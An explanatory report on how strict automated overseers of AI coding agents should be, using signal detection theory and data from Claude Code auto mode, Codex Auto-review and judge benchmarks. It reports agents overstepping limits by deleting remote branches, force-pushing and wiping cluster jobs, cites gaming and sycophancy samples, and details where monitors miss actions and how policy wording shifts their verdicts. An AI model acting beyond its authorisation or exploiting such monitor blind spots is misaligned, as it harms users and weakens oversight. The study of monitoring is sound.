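# How suspicious an automated overseer should be of the AI agents it watches

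## What an automated overseer does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and decides what to do next. The best-documented agents write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each session with an agent leaves a transcript of the user's messages, the agent's text and actions, and the results of those actions. An automated overseer is a second model that examines the agent's work, usually by reading part of the transcript, and accepts, blocks or flags it. Depending on the job, people also call it a monitor, a judge or a reviewer.

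Anthropic keeps an internal log of times its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, called the remote, that also holds their colleagues' work. The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised.

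Anthropic says an overseer should block that command, because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. But the overseer has to decide without knowing which branches the user meant, and if they meant the remote ones, blocking the command stops work they wanted.

The overseer has a policy, a set of written rules for judging the agent's actions. The policy for Claude Code comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of the servers and accounts that the user trusts. Under this policy, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not cover a batch deletion. Codex has a similar policy. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, a company can replace part of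 the policy and a user can write a local one, but the company's version takes precedence. Two overseers built on the same model can therefore treat the same deletion differently while both follow their instructions.

An overseer makes a miss when it accepts something harmful or faulty, such as a harmful deletion. It raises a false alarm when it rejects something sound, such as deleting branches that the user had listed one by one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty items that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it rejects. When the overseer can stop actions, its false alarms prevent legitimate work, which is called over-blocking. To interpret these rates, readers also need the base rate, which is the share of all examined items that are harmful or faulty.

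### What the errors cost in blocking, flagging and grading

A blocking overseer, such as Claude Code's auto mode or Auto-review in Codex, examines an action before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

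A miss lets the harm happen. The agent deletes the branches from the server, perhaps with a colleague's unfinished work on them. A false alarm usually does less harm. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent tries something else, which by Anthropic's account adds a single retry. In the branch case, the agent might ask the user which branches they meant.

False alarms that each do little harm can still do serious harm together. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If the session is running with no user to ask, the process ends, so a job left running overnight could end in its first hour. False alarms also do harm more slowly, because people get rid of checks that annoy them. Trębacz and colleagues saw this with approval prompts that went to humans. Some frustrated users switched to a mode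 without any enforced limits. A sizable minority had written a standing permission for every command that begins with the word "python", which covers almost anything an agent might do. Users seem unlikely to be more patient with a model that blocks too much.

An overseer that flags reads transcripts of actions that have already run and passes the suspicious ones to a person, who decides what to do about them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything about doing this with their own internal agents. By the time the overseer reads about the branch deletion, the branches are gone. A flag can still lead to repair, if a colleague has a copy, and to a fix that prevents the next deletion, but both chances are lost if the overseer misses it.

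Some real misses closely resemble the branch case. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors that each flag about 1% of the internal traffic they examine. A second stage of filtering discards 95% of the flags from one of them, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. Twice, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Monitoring flagged both exchanges, but neither incident made it through the full pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on other kinds of risk. A system can therefore miss something that one of its parts has flagged. A later deletion involved agents that no monitor covered. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, says that staff found out only because the jobs had vanished. Less noticeable damage could have gone undetected.

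A false alarm in flagging takes up reviewers' time but doesn't stop any work. If researchers can read 50 transcripts a week, each false alarm among them takes a place that a real case might have had. False alarms may also make reviewers trust flags less, though the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. A person had to rule on each flag, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why, but reviewers who have seen many false alarms have some reason to expect that the next flag will be another.

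The remaining job is grading, which means judging finished work such as code, an answer or a completed task. The harm a wrong grade does depends heavily on what the grade is for. In training, the grade shapes the model. A grader that passes the branch-cleaning session because the list of branches now looks tidy would teach the agent to delete broadly on a vague request, while a false alarm withholds credit from one good piece of work among very many. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accept over-sensitive graders in training, but warn that a model that learns too well to satisfy its grader may start to produce overly cautious work.

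OpenAI wants the reverse from the reviewer that comments on its programmers' code. If this reviewer misses a bug, the bug gets through. If it raises a false alarm, a programmer loses time checking the comment, and more if the programmer acts on it. OpenAI considers a comment worth making only if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. It knowingly let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep the comments reliable, reasoning that people bypass a noisy reviewer. If everyone bypasses the reviewer, it catches no bugs in practice, however well it did in testing.

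### Rejecting everything and accepting everything

An overseer that rejects everything would stop the branch deletion and every other harmful command, so its catch rate would be 100%, but it would also stop the agent from doing anything useful. An overseer that accepts everything would never raise a false alarm. So when only one of the two rates is quoted, an overseer that never reads the transcript can match or beat it. Claude Code offers something close to each of these overseers. Its `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option turns off the permission prompts and lets the agent act freely, while its `dontAsk` mode denies calls instead of asking the user about them.

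Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be badly misleading when faults are rare, because an overseer can score well while missing most of them. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

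In that study, Jain and colleagues treat "valid" as the positive verdict, so a "false positive" is invalid feedback that the judge accepted, and the "true negative rate" is what other studies would call a catch rate. Anthropic uses "false positive" for the opposite error, a harmless action that the overseer blocks. Here, "false alarm" always means rejecting something sound, and "miss" always means accepting something harmful or faulty, whatever terms the original study used.

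The table below compares the two extreme overseers with the real judges in those terms. Its accuracy column is calculated from the two rates and the 7.5% base rate.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Judge that accepts 96% of valid and catches 25% of invalid feedback | 25% | 4% | 90.7% |
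| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge with the highest catch rate | 53.5% | 16.2% | 81.5% |

The overseer that accepts everything scores highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that caught more invalid feedback than any other judge, scores lower than a judge that caught less than half as much. This order depends on the base rate. If half the feedback had been invalid, the same overseers would have ranked in reverse, with accepting everything scoring 50%, the judge in the third row 60.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 69%.

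Judging an overseer requires both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. An overseer that rejects at random half the time will catch half of the harmful items but also reject half of the sound ones, so its verdicts carry no information. The same is true whenever the two rates are equal. A catch rate of 50% is quite respectable, though, if the false-alarm rate is 1%.

### Why the work goes to models, and what that leaves open

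By default, Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. This works poorly when users approve 97% of the prompts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and it cannot work at all when the user is asleep. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. The same engineer often runs three or four sessions at once.

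The other jobs also involve too much material for people to read. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, Trębacz and colleagues report. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than seventy working years. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. At that base rate, even an overseer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would have raised about 480 false alarms.

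When a model does the overseeing, someone still has to decide how readily it should reject. An overseer strict enough to stop every command like the branch deletion will also stop some that users wanted. How many of these mistaken rejections are worth tolerating depends on whether they go to an agent that can simply retry or a researcher with 50 transcripts to read.

Overseers also differ in how close they are to the agent. An overseer may read the agent's own account of what it is doing, share its conversation, or be the same model. Claude Code's auto mode hides the agent's prose from its overseer, while the reviewer in Codex sees the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning. The choice can matter a great deal. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that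 the systems under attack were simulated. The other question to answer is whether closeness of these kinds generally leads an overseer to adopt the agent's view.

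## Being suspicious is different from being good at spotting trouble

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as much of the invalid feedback on students' programs as most other judges, but it also rejected far more of the valid feedback. Comparing these two rates doesn't show whether it was better at telling valid feedback from invalid or just rejected more of everything.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how suspicious an overseer is from how good it is at spotting trouble. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone. David Green and John Swets set it out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and the current textbook is *Detection Theory*, by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman. Researchers have also used the theory to study airport baggage screeners and the diagnosis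 of disease from medical images, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*.

### The cut-off and the curve

Suppose an overseer scores every action by how risky it looks. Harmful actions score higher on average than sound ones, but scores vary a lot within each group. Deleting twelve branches from a shared server looks alarming, even when the user has named those branches and asked the agent to delete them, while a harmful command can look routine. On a chart, the scores form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for harmful actions to the right of the one for sound actions.

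The overseer picks a cut-off and rejects everything that scores above it. The catch rate is the share of the harmful distribution above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound distribution above it. Because the distributions overlap, no cut-off gets everything right. The overseer never has to write down a score, since a researcher can use the theory to calculate the distance between the distributions and the position of the cut-off from the two rates.

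Lowering the cut-off raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from an overseer that accepts everything to one that rejects everything. If the two distributions coincide, the curve is a straight diagonal and the overseer's verdicts are worthless at any cut-off. The further apart they are, the more the curve bulges towards perfect performance. The overseer's skill determines which curve it is on, and its readiness to reject determines its operating point on that curve.

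Two formulas turn a pair of rates into a measure of each:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1, and z(98%) is about 2.

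Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the middles of the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. An overseer with a negative c rejects readily, while one with a positive c rejects only on stronger signs of trouble.

An overseer that catches 84% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones has a d' (how well it tells harmful actions from sound ones) of about 2 and a c (its bias toward approving or rejecting) of 0. An overseer that catches 98% and wrongly rejects 50% also has a d' of about 2, but its c is about −1. One that catches only 50% and wrongly rejects 2% has the same d' and a c of about +1. If half of all actions were harmful, the first overseer would be right 84% of the time and the other two 74%, although all three are equally good at telling harmful actions from sound ones.

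Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI overseers in *Beyond Accuracy*. They point out that a change in accuracy can come from a change in either sensitivity or criterion, and that the two need different remedies. An overseer with low sensitivity needs to be replaced with a more capable model. An overseer with a badly placed criterion needs recalibrating, because a more capable replacement could have the same problem.

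For the feedback judges, the formulas give Gemini 2.5 Pro a d' of 1.07 and a criterion of +0.45. A judge with a catch rate of exactly 25% and a false-alarm rate of exactly 4% has a d' of 1.08 and a criterion of +1.21. On these figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than that judge at recognising invalid feedback, and it caught twice as much only because it rejected feedback more readily.

### Auto mode's error rates

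Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code's auto mode to repeat the calculation for an overseer in real use. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Whatever it flags goes to a slower second stage, which rereads the same transcript and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, and separately on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The table converts Anthropic's miss rates to catch rates and adds d' and c, calculated from the formulas above.

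| Harmful actions tested | Stages | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | First only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| 52 real overeager actions | Both | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | +0.85 |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | First only | 98.2% | 8.5% | 3.5 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Both | 94.3% | 0.4% | 4.2 | +0.54 |

For the first row, z(93.4%) is 1.51 and z(8.5%) is −1.37. Their difference, d', is 2.88. Their sum is 0.14, and multiplying that by −0.5 gives a c of −0.07. So the first stage's cut-off is almost exactly halfway between the two distributions, even though that stage is told to err on the side of blocking.

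Adding the second stage cuts false alarms from about 8.5% of sound actions to about 0.4%, but raises misses from 6.6% to 17% of the real overeager actions. By the formulas, the second stage made the overseer both more lenient and better at telling sound actions from overeager ones, though it would seem worse to someone who looked only at the misses.

Anthropic could not have got the same result just by making the first stage more lenient. If the first stage had kept its d' of 2.88 and raised its cut-off until false alarms fell to 0.4%, its catch rate would have dropped to about 59%. The two stages together caught 83%, and the difference comes from their greater sensitivity.

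The table also shows that c depends on which harmful actions are tested. The first stage has a c of −0.07 on one set and −0.36 on the other, even though the overseer, its instruction and its false-alarm rate are the same. The synthetic leaks are easier to spot, so their distribution is further to the right, which also moves the halfway point from which c is measured. Comparing the c of two overseers therefore makes sense only if both have judged the same material. Landy avoids this problem by measuring the cut-off from the middle of the sound distribution. On that measure, the first stage is at 1.37 and the full system at 2.65, whichever harmful actions Anthropic tests.

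### How far to trust the calculation

The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small language models that answered trivia questions. It used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. In every condition, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, whose distribution was only 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide.

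Those models were answering questions, not overseeing an agent, and much larger models may differ. But if harmful actions vary more than sound ones by a similar amount, part of auto mode's apparent gain in sensitivity disappears. At a ratio of 0.52, raising the first stage's cut-off alone would have caught about 80% of the real overeager actions. The system actually caught 83%, a difference of one or two actions out of 52. On the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the same adjustment gives about 92%, against an actual 94.3%, which is a little more convincing because the sample is larger. The second stage clearly made the system more lenient and probably made it more discerning, but how much more discerning depends on the assumed ratio, which nobody has checked for this overseer.

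Even without that problem, 52 actions is a small sample. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

The two rates also come from different data. The false alarms come from ordinary work by Anthropic employees, whose projects may not resemble a customer's. The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. If what people overlook is also hard for a model to spot, the overseer's real sensitivity is lower than the table shows.

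Another assumption is that an overseer's cut-off can change without changing its sensitivity. This is true in the formulas, but a written instruction to a model may change both. When Cacioli prompted two of the models to be cautious, the cut-off barely moved and sensitivity fell slightly.

### Five meanings of "sceptical"

People who ask for a more sceptical overseer may want it to do any of five things: expect misbehaviour from this agent, reject on little evidence, give great weight to harm, apply strict rules, or disbelieve what the agent says about its own actions. Each could have stopped the branch deletion, but for a different reason, and an overseer can do one without the others.

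An overseer that expects misbehaviour has a belief about the agent before it looks at the action. If it knows that the agent deleted a colleague's work last week, it might block the branch deletion but allow the identical command from an agent with a clean record. Landy gives the example of waiting for a friend on a foggy night, when the slightest sound of footsteps is enough to conclude that the friend has arrived. The same sound would not be enough on a road that people rarely use.

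An overseer can treat harm as serious without believing it is likely. A baggage screener knows that almost no suitcase contains a bomb, which is a reason to search few of them. But a missed bomb could destroy a plane, while a false alarm only annoys a passenger, which is a reason to search many. The screener can therefore open a bag while thinking it almost certainly harmless. In the same way, an overseer could think that the agent had very probably picked the right branches and still block the command because nobody could undo it. In Landy's model, how likely harm is thought to be and how bad each mistake would be affect the cut-off separately, and their effects add together. Finding the best cut-off from the two takes a separate calculation.

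An overseer may also reject actions on little evidence without any particular view of the agent or the costs. The instruction to "err on the side of blocking" in auto mode's first stage calls for more blocking without specifying how often agents misbehave or how much a lost branch matters. An overseer with a very low cut-off might stop both the branch deletion and the deletion of a temporary file simply because each command contains the word "delete".

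Strict rules change what counts as harmful. Under Claude Code's policy, the deletion is unauthorised because the agent chose the branches itself, even if every one of them was years out of date. A looser policy could let agents delete any branch whose contents are already in the main project. The same deletion might then be sound, and blocking it would be a false alarm. The error rates under the two policies are not comparable, because an action that counts as harmful under one might be harmless under the other, even though the overseer's skill and cut-off are the same. An overseer with a strict policy can also have a high cut-off, enforcing many rules but blocking only when it is sure that the agent has broken one.

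Disbelieving the agent changes what the overseer uses as evidence. Suppose the agent had written that all the branches belonged to the user. An overseer that believed this would lose one of its main reasons to worry, while one that didn't would look for support elsewhere, such as in the user's own messages. If the user had listed the branches one by one, it could approve the deletion without relying on the agent's claim. Ignoring the agent's account might raise or lower sensitivity, depending on how often such accounts are true and whether the same facts appear elsewhere in the transcript.

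Auto mode is a mixture of these, so neither "sceptical" nor "trusting" describes it fully. Anthropic says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, and it tuned the overseer for agents that are overeager or honestly mistaken. The design is therefore not based on expecting bad intent. The overseer's rules are strict, and it never sees the agent's explanations, yet with both stages running, its criterion of +0.85 is on the lenient side.

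The distinction also matters for fixing errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission for the action. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Making the overseer more suspicious of the agent would not obviously help, because the overseer misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the overseer's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

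### Auditors have had this argument already

Auditors check a company's accounts for error and fraud, relying largely on records and explanations from the company's own managers. An overseer that reads an agent's account of its work is in a similar position. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, auditors openly trusted management until the late 1930s. They then moved to "trust but verify", and more recently towards assuming some dishonesty from the start.

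*Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) describes the two positions that now compete in auditing. A neutral auditor neither believes nor disbelieves the managers, while an auditor with presumptive doubt assumes they are dishonest to some degree unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

The argument for neutrality is that an auditor who has not taken a side will weigh evidence on both sides fairly. Presuming dishonesty may lead an auditor to mistake innocent irregularities for fraud and spend time on accounts that are in order. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, add that scepticism involves critical analysis of the evidence as well as doubt, and an auditor can have plenty of doubt without doing much analysis.

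The main objection is that neutrality is hard to keep up. An auditor who has dealt with the same pleasant, honest managers for years will tend to believe them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's old fraud standard told auditors to stay sceptical whatever their past experience of the managers' honesty. According to the board's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), it deleted the reference to past experience because it wants auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes" and was concerned that even mentioning past experience might weaken their scepticism.

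Supporters of presumptive doubt point out that fraud is hidden, often by the people best placed to hide it. A fraudulent company would try to produce records that look normal, so such records should reassure an auditor less than they seem to. Quadackers and colleagues found some evidence for this view in a study of 96 auditors from one large firm in the Netherlands, using one questionnaire that reflects neutrality and another that measures distrust of other people. Distrust predicted sceptical judgments and decisions better than neutrality did, particularly where the risk was higher. Auditing standards call for more scepticism in those cases, so the researchers concluded that the findings support presumptive doubt.

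Presumptive doubt may make auditors more suspicious without making them any better at finding fraud, and this experiment does not answer that objection. Quadackers and colleagues looked at how sceptical the auditors' judgments were, and that distrustful people judge more sceptically is not very surprising. In signal detection terms, the result concerns the criterion, but the case for presumptive doubt also depends on how it affects false alarms and sensitivity.

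The standards avoid choosing between the two attitudes by separating what an auditor believes from what an auditor must check. The US securities regulator's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) summarises an older American rule of this kind. Auditors could believe that management was honest, but they could not let that belief lead them to accept less than persuasive evidence.

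The IAASB's new fraud standard, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, takes a similar approach. It drops a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason not to, though the general principle remains in another standard. It also forbids auditors to design their checks with a bias towards evidence that supports management's claims or against evidence that contradicts them. Both biases would favour management, so the rule guards against too much trust without requiring auditors to presume dishonesty.

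Claude Code's policy resembles the American rule. The overseer may assume the agent means well, but it still has to find that the user permitted the action.

The comparison fails in one important respect. An auditor who doubts a manager's answer can check it, for instance against information from outside the company, and the better evidence improves the auditor's sensitivity. An overseer that can only allow or block can respond to doubt only by blocking more often. In the branch case, letting the overseer look up who had last worked on each branch would help more than making it more suspicious of the agent.

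## How the choice of model and the wording of its instructions set its strictness

People who want a stricter or more lenient overseer can usually either choose a different model or change its instructions. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from models that judge answers or short pieces of work, though one detailed study used transcripts of agents.

### Strictness before any tuning

The judges of feedback on students' programs leaned heavily towards accepting it, which Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness". Their estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid therefore tended to exceed the human experts' figure, which made the models under review look better than they were. The estimates also varied a lot. The experts found 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, an Alibaba model, to be valid, while the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The 75.2% estimate,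 from a judge that rejected far too much, was the largest error by any judge in the study.

On a different task, some models lean strict and others lean lenient. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half contain misbehaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart written for the same task. Some of the misbehaviour is explicit, such as insecure code. Some is sycophancy, where a hint in the question leads the monitored model to a wrong answer it would not otherwise have given. The rest is gaming, such as inventing academic references after the prompt mentions that nobody will check them.

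The monitors' miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%, and their false-alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least misbehaviour but raised a moderate number of false alarms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly ever flagged harmless work but missed more misbehaviour than most of the monitors. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models flagged harmless work very often.

Across the 22 models, the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54. If the monitors were equally skilled and differed only in strictness, those with fewer misses would have more false alarms, and the correlation would be close to −1. If they differed only in skill, the better ones would make fewer errors of both kinds, and the correlation would be positive. The actual figure suggests that they differ in both, and that strictness accounts for a good deal of the variation.

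These models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones differ just as much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges. Given the verified correct answers, each judge marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult exam questions as right or wrong.

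All 60 judges were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but they varied more in the kinds of error they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. If a judge makes ten errors and eight of them are accepting a wrong answer, its leniency is 80%, however many answers it accepts overall. Changing only the model shifted accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points and leniency by an average of 23.2.

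The contrast was greatest on 124 "near-agreement" items, where at least 90% of the judges, but not all, gave the same verdict. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b had a leniency of 0% on these items, so every error they made was a wrong rejection. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 100%, perhaps partly because the answers came from another Google model.

Those extremes rest on few errors. At most six of the 60 judges could dissent on any near-agreement item, so the average judge made between two and twelve errors across all 124. The majority verdict also served as the truth for these items, so an "error" here is a disagreement with most of the other judges. The direction of each model's dissent is still striking. In a separate experiment, where the same ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, each model tended to err in the same direction on both, rating either too high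 or too low.

You can't reliably predict a model's strictness from the company that made it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more than any other judge of student feedback, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge of exam answers. A developer who replaces an overseer with a newer model, even one from the same company, should therefore expect the overseer's strictness to change. A test that reports only accuracy could easily miss that change.

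### Telling an overseer to be strict or lenient

Instructions seem the obvious way to correct a model that is too strict or too lenient, and developers already use them, for instance to steer OpenAI's code reviewer. But instructions can control strictness reliably only if models respond to wording about thresholds, such as "any violation" or "clear violations". A small change in the standard must also make a small change in the verdicts. Other changes in wording should not affect the verdicts, or someone tidying up a policy could alter its strictness by accident.

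In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested all of this on transcripts of AI agents. They kept each transcript the same, changed the policy, and counted how many of a judge's verdicts flipped between "safe" and "unsafe". Their main judges were four small, cheap models of the kind developers use for high-volume checking.

Two policies, one strict and one lenient, cover the same six kinds of harm, including fraud, sharing user data without permission, and taking consequential actions that the user did not verify. The strict policy uses phrases like "must not" and "no exceptions" and instructs the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly" and instructs the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

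Models respond to threshold language in the intended direction. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts on 200 transcripts, and 59% of the verdicts from a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe".

Whether the response was in proportion depends on which verdicts should have flipped. Most of the transcripts came from ASSEBench, a public test set in which people labelled every transcript twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a transcript clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. A judge that applied the two standards as people do would change its verdict on all the ambiguous transcripts and none of the clear ones.

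The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped under the full switch, separately for clear and ambiguous transcripts. The last two columns show the flips from smaller edits to an ordinary policy, minus those that occur when the same prompt is run again.

| Judge | Strict to lenient, clear | Strict to lenient, ambiguous | "Must not" to "should avoid" | Moving an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
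| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% | −2.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | not reported | not reported | 1.2% | −0.8% |

All four small judges flipped more often on ambiguous transcripts than on clear ones, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that the judges work as they should. But the gap is small for most of them, and they also flipped on between 30% and 68% of the clear transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped at nearly the same rate on both groups.

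This looks like a large overreaction, but the strict policy may set a higher standard than the people who labelled ASSEBench used. Under the strict policy, for example, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorised "that exact recipient". Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. If the user said nothing about the recipient, sharing the data is therefore unsafe under the strict policy but probably not under the lenient one. Switching policies changed what counts as harmful as well as how much evidence the judge should require, so some of the flips on clear transcripts may have been correct.

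The smaller edits are better evidence that verdicts do not shift in proportion to how much an edit changes a rule's meaning. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" weakens a rule, but it changed few verdicts beyond ordinary variation. Moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the front does not change what the rule permits, yet it changed more verdicts than the weaker wording did for all four small judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the largest difference, with 9.1% excess flips from moving the exception and none from the weaker wording.

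Much of the full switch's effect may therefore come from its explicit instruction about doubtful cases, and less from the choice between "must" and "should". Nobody has tested that instruction alone, so this is a guess. If it is right, a developer who wants a stricter overseer would do better to tell it what to do when the evidence is unclear than to change every "should" to "must".

The effect of an instruction also depends heavily on the model. The same change in instructions flipped more than twice as many verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2 as for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test later, the total share of verdicts flipped fell from 32% to 24% for Haiku and from 70.5% to 62% for DeepSeek. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so an overseer's strictness may change after a developer has set it.

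### Wording that should make no difference

Weng and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite meant to preserve a policy's meaning: moving exceptions, switching sentences between active and passive, and replacing words with synonyms. Three people checked the rewrites against the originals on six points, including which actions each rule covered, who had to justify an action, and what the judge should do when unsure. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three agreed that nothing had changed.

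Even with an identical prompt and settings meant to remove randomness, judges gave inconsistent verdicts between 0.7% and 6.8% of the time. The researchers measured this rate for each judge and subtracted it from the rate at which verdicts flipped after rewording. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini, the least consistent judge, would have looked like the one most affected by wording. With it, GPT-5.4-mini had only 1.1% excess flips across the three kinds of rewrite, compared with 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

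Replacing a phrase in the policy with a synonym can change a judge's verdict. In one transcript, an agent republished material from a public-health website, and both human labels for this action are "safe". Under the original policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe all three times. When the policy said "is prohibited from" instead of "must not", DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the same action unsafe, explaining that the agent had not checked its right to use copyrighted content. In another case, the same substitution changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict from unsafe to safe.

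Irrelevant additions had a more consistent effect. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped. Some of these flips are ordinary variation, but 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that official-looking details make a policy seem stricter. A company that adds an audit stamp to its policy might therefore unintentionally make its overseer slightly more suspicious.

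There is independent evidence from ordinary judging tasks that rewording instructions changes verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under pairs of differently worded instructions, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Compared with repeating the same prompt, rewording it lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on these yes-or-no questions and by 18.1 points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. The effects on two other tasks were smaller and less certain. Unlike the policy rewrites, these pairs were not independently checked to confirm that they meant the same thing, so some of the difference may reflect a real difference in the request. The results also do not show whether one wording made the judges stricter.

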